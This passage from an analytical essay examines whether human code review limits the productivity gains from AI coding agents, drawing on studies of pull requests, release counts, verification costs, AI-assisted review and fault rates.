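For any weight θ on code, the paper gives the ceiling as (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) when σ is below 1. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more. Raising the weight on code from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 26% more output to 115%. Keeping equal weights but setting σ to 0.5 raises it to 100%. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the data do not fit them at every stage. Pull requests rose by 65%, which is above the 26% ceiling that would apply if code had a weight of 0.5 at that stage and agents helped only with writing it. In the paper's model, however, interactive agents also help people prepare commits and pull requests.

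The ceiling also holds only if people do no more review than before. Suppose a team spends one hour on coding and one on review, and AI then cuts the coding time to zero. If the team spends both hours on review, the ceiling doubles from 1.26 to 2.52 times the original output. A tool that let people review twice as fast would have the same effect. The firms Chen and Stratton studied did move labour towards review, though people who don't know the code may not review it as well as those who do.

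An elasticity below 1 also means that review takes up a growing share of spending as code gets cheaper, even if the price of an hour of review stays the same. Suppose a firm spends equal amounts on code and review, and the price of code then falls to a tenth. With σ = 0.25, the firm would use about 1.8 times as much code for each hour of review (10^0.25). It would then spend about 18 cents on code for every dollar on review, so review's share of spending would rise from 50% to 85%.

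### Other reasons for slow releases

Demirer and colleagues inferred a human bottleneck because the gains shrink from stage to stage. They did not measure how long anyone spent on review, and other causes could produce a similar pattern.

Agents often write wordier code than people do, as the paper acknowledges, so a large increase in lines can contain a much smaller increase in useful work. The number of releases, however, could understate the gain. If a developer publishes a new version every month and AI doubles the number of improvements in each one, output doubles but the number of releases stays the same. Chen and Stratton checked for a similar problem in their own data by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown.

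The effect on releases built up over the 30 weeks, so it may not have reached its full size. The main data come from public repositories and leave out companies' internal software. They also cover developers who adopted agents in 2025, before the current models came out.

Much of the delay in releasing software comes from causes other than checking code. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, legal compliance and release procedures as long-standing causes. It cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies. Developers were very active on their separate copies of the code, but the flow of changes into main versions was flat or falling. Checking code can add to these delays. The article also quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, who lists verification, code review and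 security among the things that now slow down the team behind Claude Code.

Releasing more software would not guarantee that anyone used it. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces and found that new apps had increased on most of them since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and faster review would not help with either problem.

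### A falling cost to automate and a slower cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Their model assigns two costs to every kind of task. The cost to automate is what it takes to have AI do the task, and it falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what it takes a person to confirm that the result is right. It falls slowly, if at all, because people have limited hours, learn from experience and often have to wait to see how things turn out.

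The two costs divide tasks into four groups:

| | People can afford to verify the result | People cannot afford to verify the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Porting a well-tested program belongs in the safe industrial zone. A large new program with no specification and few tests may belong in the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write it in days but a person might need months to check whether it works. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap", and argue that it will keep widening as computing power grows.

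They also expect companies to use unverified work, because the companies get the savings while other people bear some of the harm. Under the cost model for a single patch, a company that bears only a quarter of the damage from a wrong patch will pay for an extra check only if it cuts false acceptances by four times as much as a company bearing all the damage would require.

The supply of capable reviewers could also shrink. Catalini and colleagues point out that junior staff become experts by doing routine work. If agents take over that work, fewer people will learn enough to check it later. This prediction will take years to test, but Woodruff's figures on who reviews code suggest that familiarity with a program matters a great deal.

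### Does verification have to take human time?

The model's central assumption, that human time limits verification, is already false for some code. Bun's test suite replaced much of the reading people would otherwise have done, and proof checkers can do the same. These checks get cheaper to run as computing gets cheaper. People have to write the tests or the specification first, but they can reuse them for every later version.

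Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the models share blind spots. Shen and colleagues found that two Claude models tended to miss the same faults, but a patch that either model accepted was still more likely to be correct than an unreviewed one. An AI review is therefore useful evidence if a team accounts for its error rate, but treating it as proof would be misleading.

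Human time limits only the checking that people still have to do, so better automatic checks can greatly raise the number of changes a reviewer can oversee, though they never remove the limit. A reviewer who has 30 hours a week and spends half an hour on each change can handle 60 changes a week. If automatic checks settle 95% of changes and people review only the rest, the same reviewer can oversee 1,200 a week. If automatic checks settle 99%, the figure is 6,000.

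Whether the gap widens depends on how fast the number of changes grows and how fast the share needing human review falls. If agents double the number of changes every year, that share must halve every year to keep reviewers' workload constant. Faster human review would also help. Catalini and colleagues accept that verification can improve, and recommend heavy investment in tools that make AI's work easier to observe and check. They forecast that verification will improve more slowly than automation, but no law of economics guarantees this.

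### Are cheaper checks reducing the load?

AI review has not yet clearly shortened pull request queues. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), also written by AI, summarises a November study by Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill, who surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers thought AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who didn't. The tools handled simple checks, while the number of pull requests grew and some developers stopped reading their own code before submitting it. Developers with the longest queues may have been the most eager to try AI review, so the comparison does not show that it is useless.

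Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports a much better result from a trial with 18 of its own engineers. After they turned on an AI reviewer, the number of pull requests they completed more than doubled. But Jellyfish says they did not write more code, so each pull request must have been much smaller on average. Smaller changes are easier to review, but the increase in pull requests does not mean that output doubled.

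Teams can save more human time by deciding which changes need human review at all, as Meta does with RADAR. The average firm in Chen and Stratton's study would have to cut review labour by about 30% to return it to its earlier level. A saving of that size seems possible, since Vercel merges 58% of the pull requests in its largest repository without human review. But low-risk changes usually take less time to review than others. If 58% of changes accounted for only 20% of review time, merging them all without human review would not save enough.

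Routing also becomes less useful if agents take on harder work. A company can safely exempt changes to documentation and styling, but the additional changes may be to payment or security code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the number for routine maintenance, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

### Will better models need less checking?

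Models could reduce the need for oversight by making fewer mistakes. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. In their model, each hour of human review can cover more AI output as its quality improves. If the output needed no review, the limit on that stage would disappear.

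The total number of faults falls only if quality improves faster than volume grows. If checks stay the same, the number of wrong changes that reach users depends on how many changes are submitted multiplied by the share that are wrong. If a company submits 3.1 times as many changes as before, and 15% used to be wrong, that share must fall below 5% to keep the number of faults from growing.

The available evidence does not show an improvement that large. Bug reports per developer stayed about the same at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, but reviewers there also worked harder. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers reversed stayed steady while the number of changes tripled, so the number of reversals must have roughly tripled too. In METR's data, the gap between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers appeared to widen, though the trend could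 be due to chance.

Faults could become harder to find even if their number stays steady. If one change in seven is wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 changes will usually see two or three faults. If one in a hundred is wrong, the same reviewer will usually see none. Each review then prevents less damage on average, so the best review time under the single-patch cost model is shorter. Shorter reviews make sense for a small display fault that can be quickly repaired. For a security flaw that would take up thousands of hours, careful review can still be worthwhile at one fault in a hundred, but the firm must pay for about a hundred reviews to catch each one.
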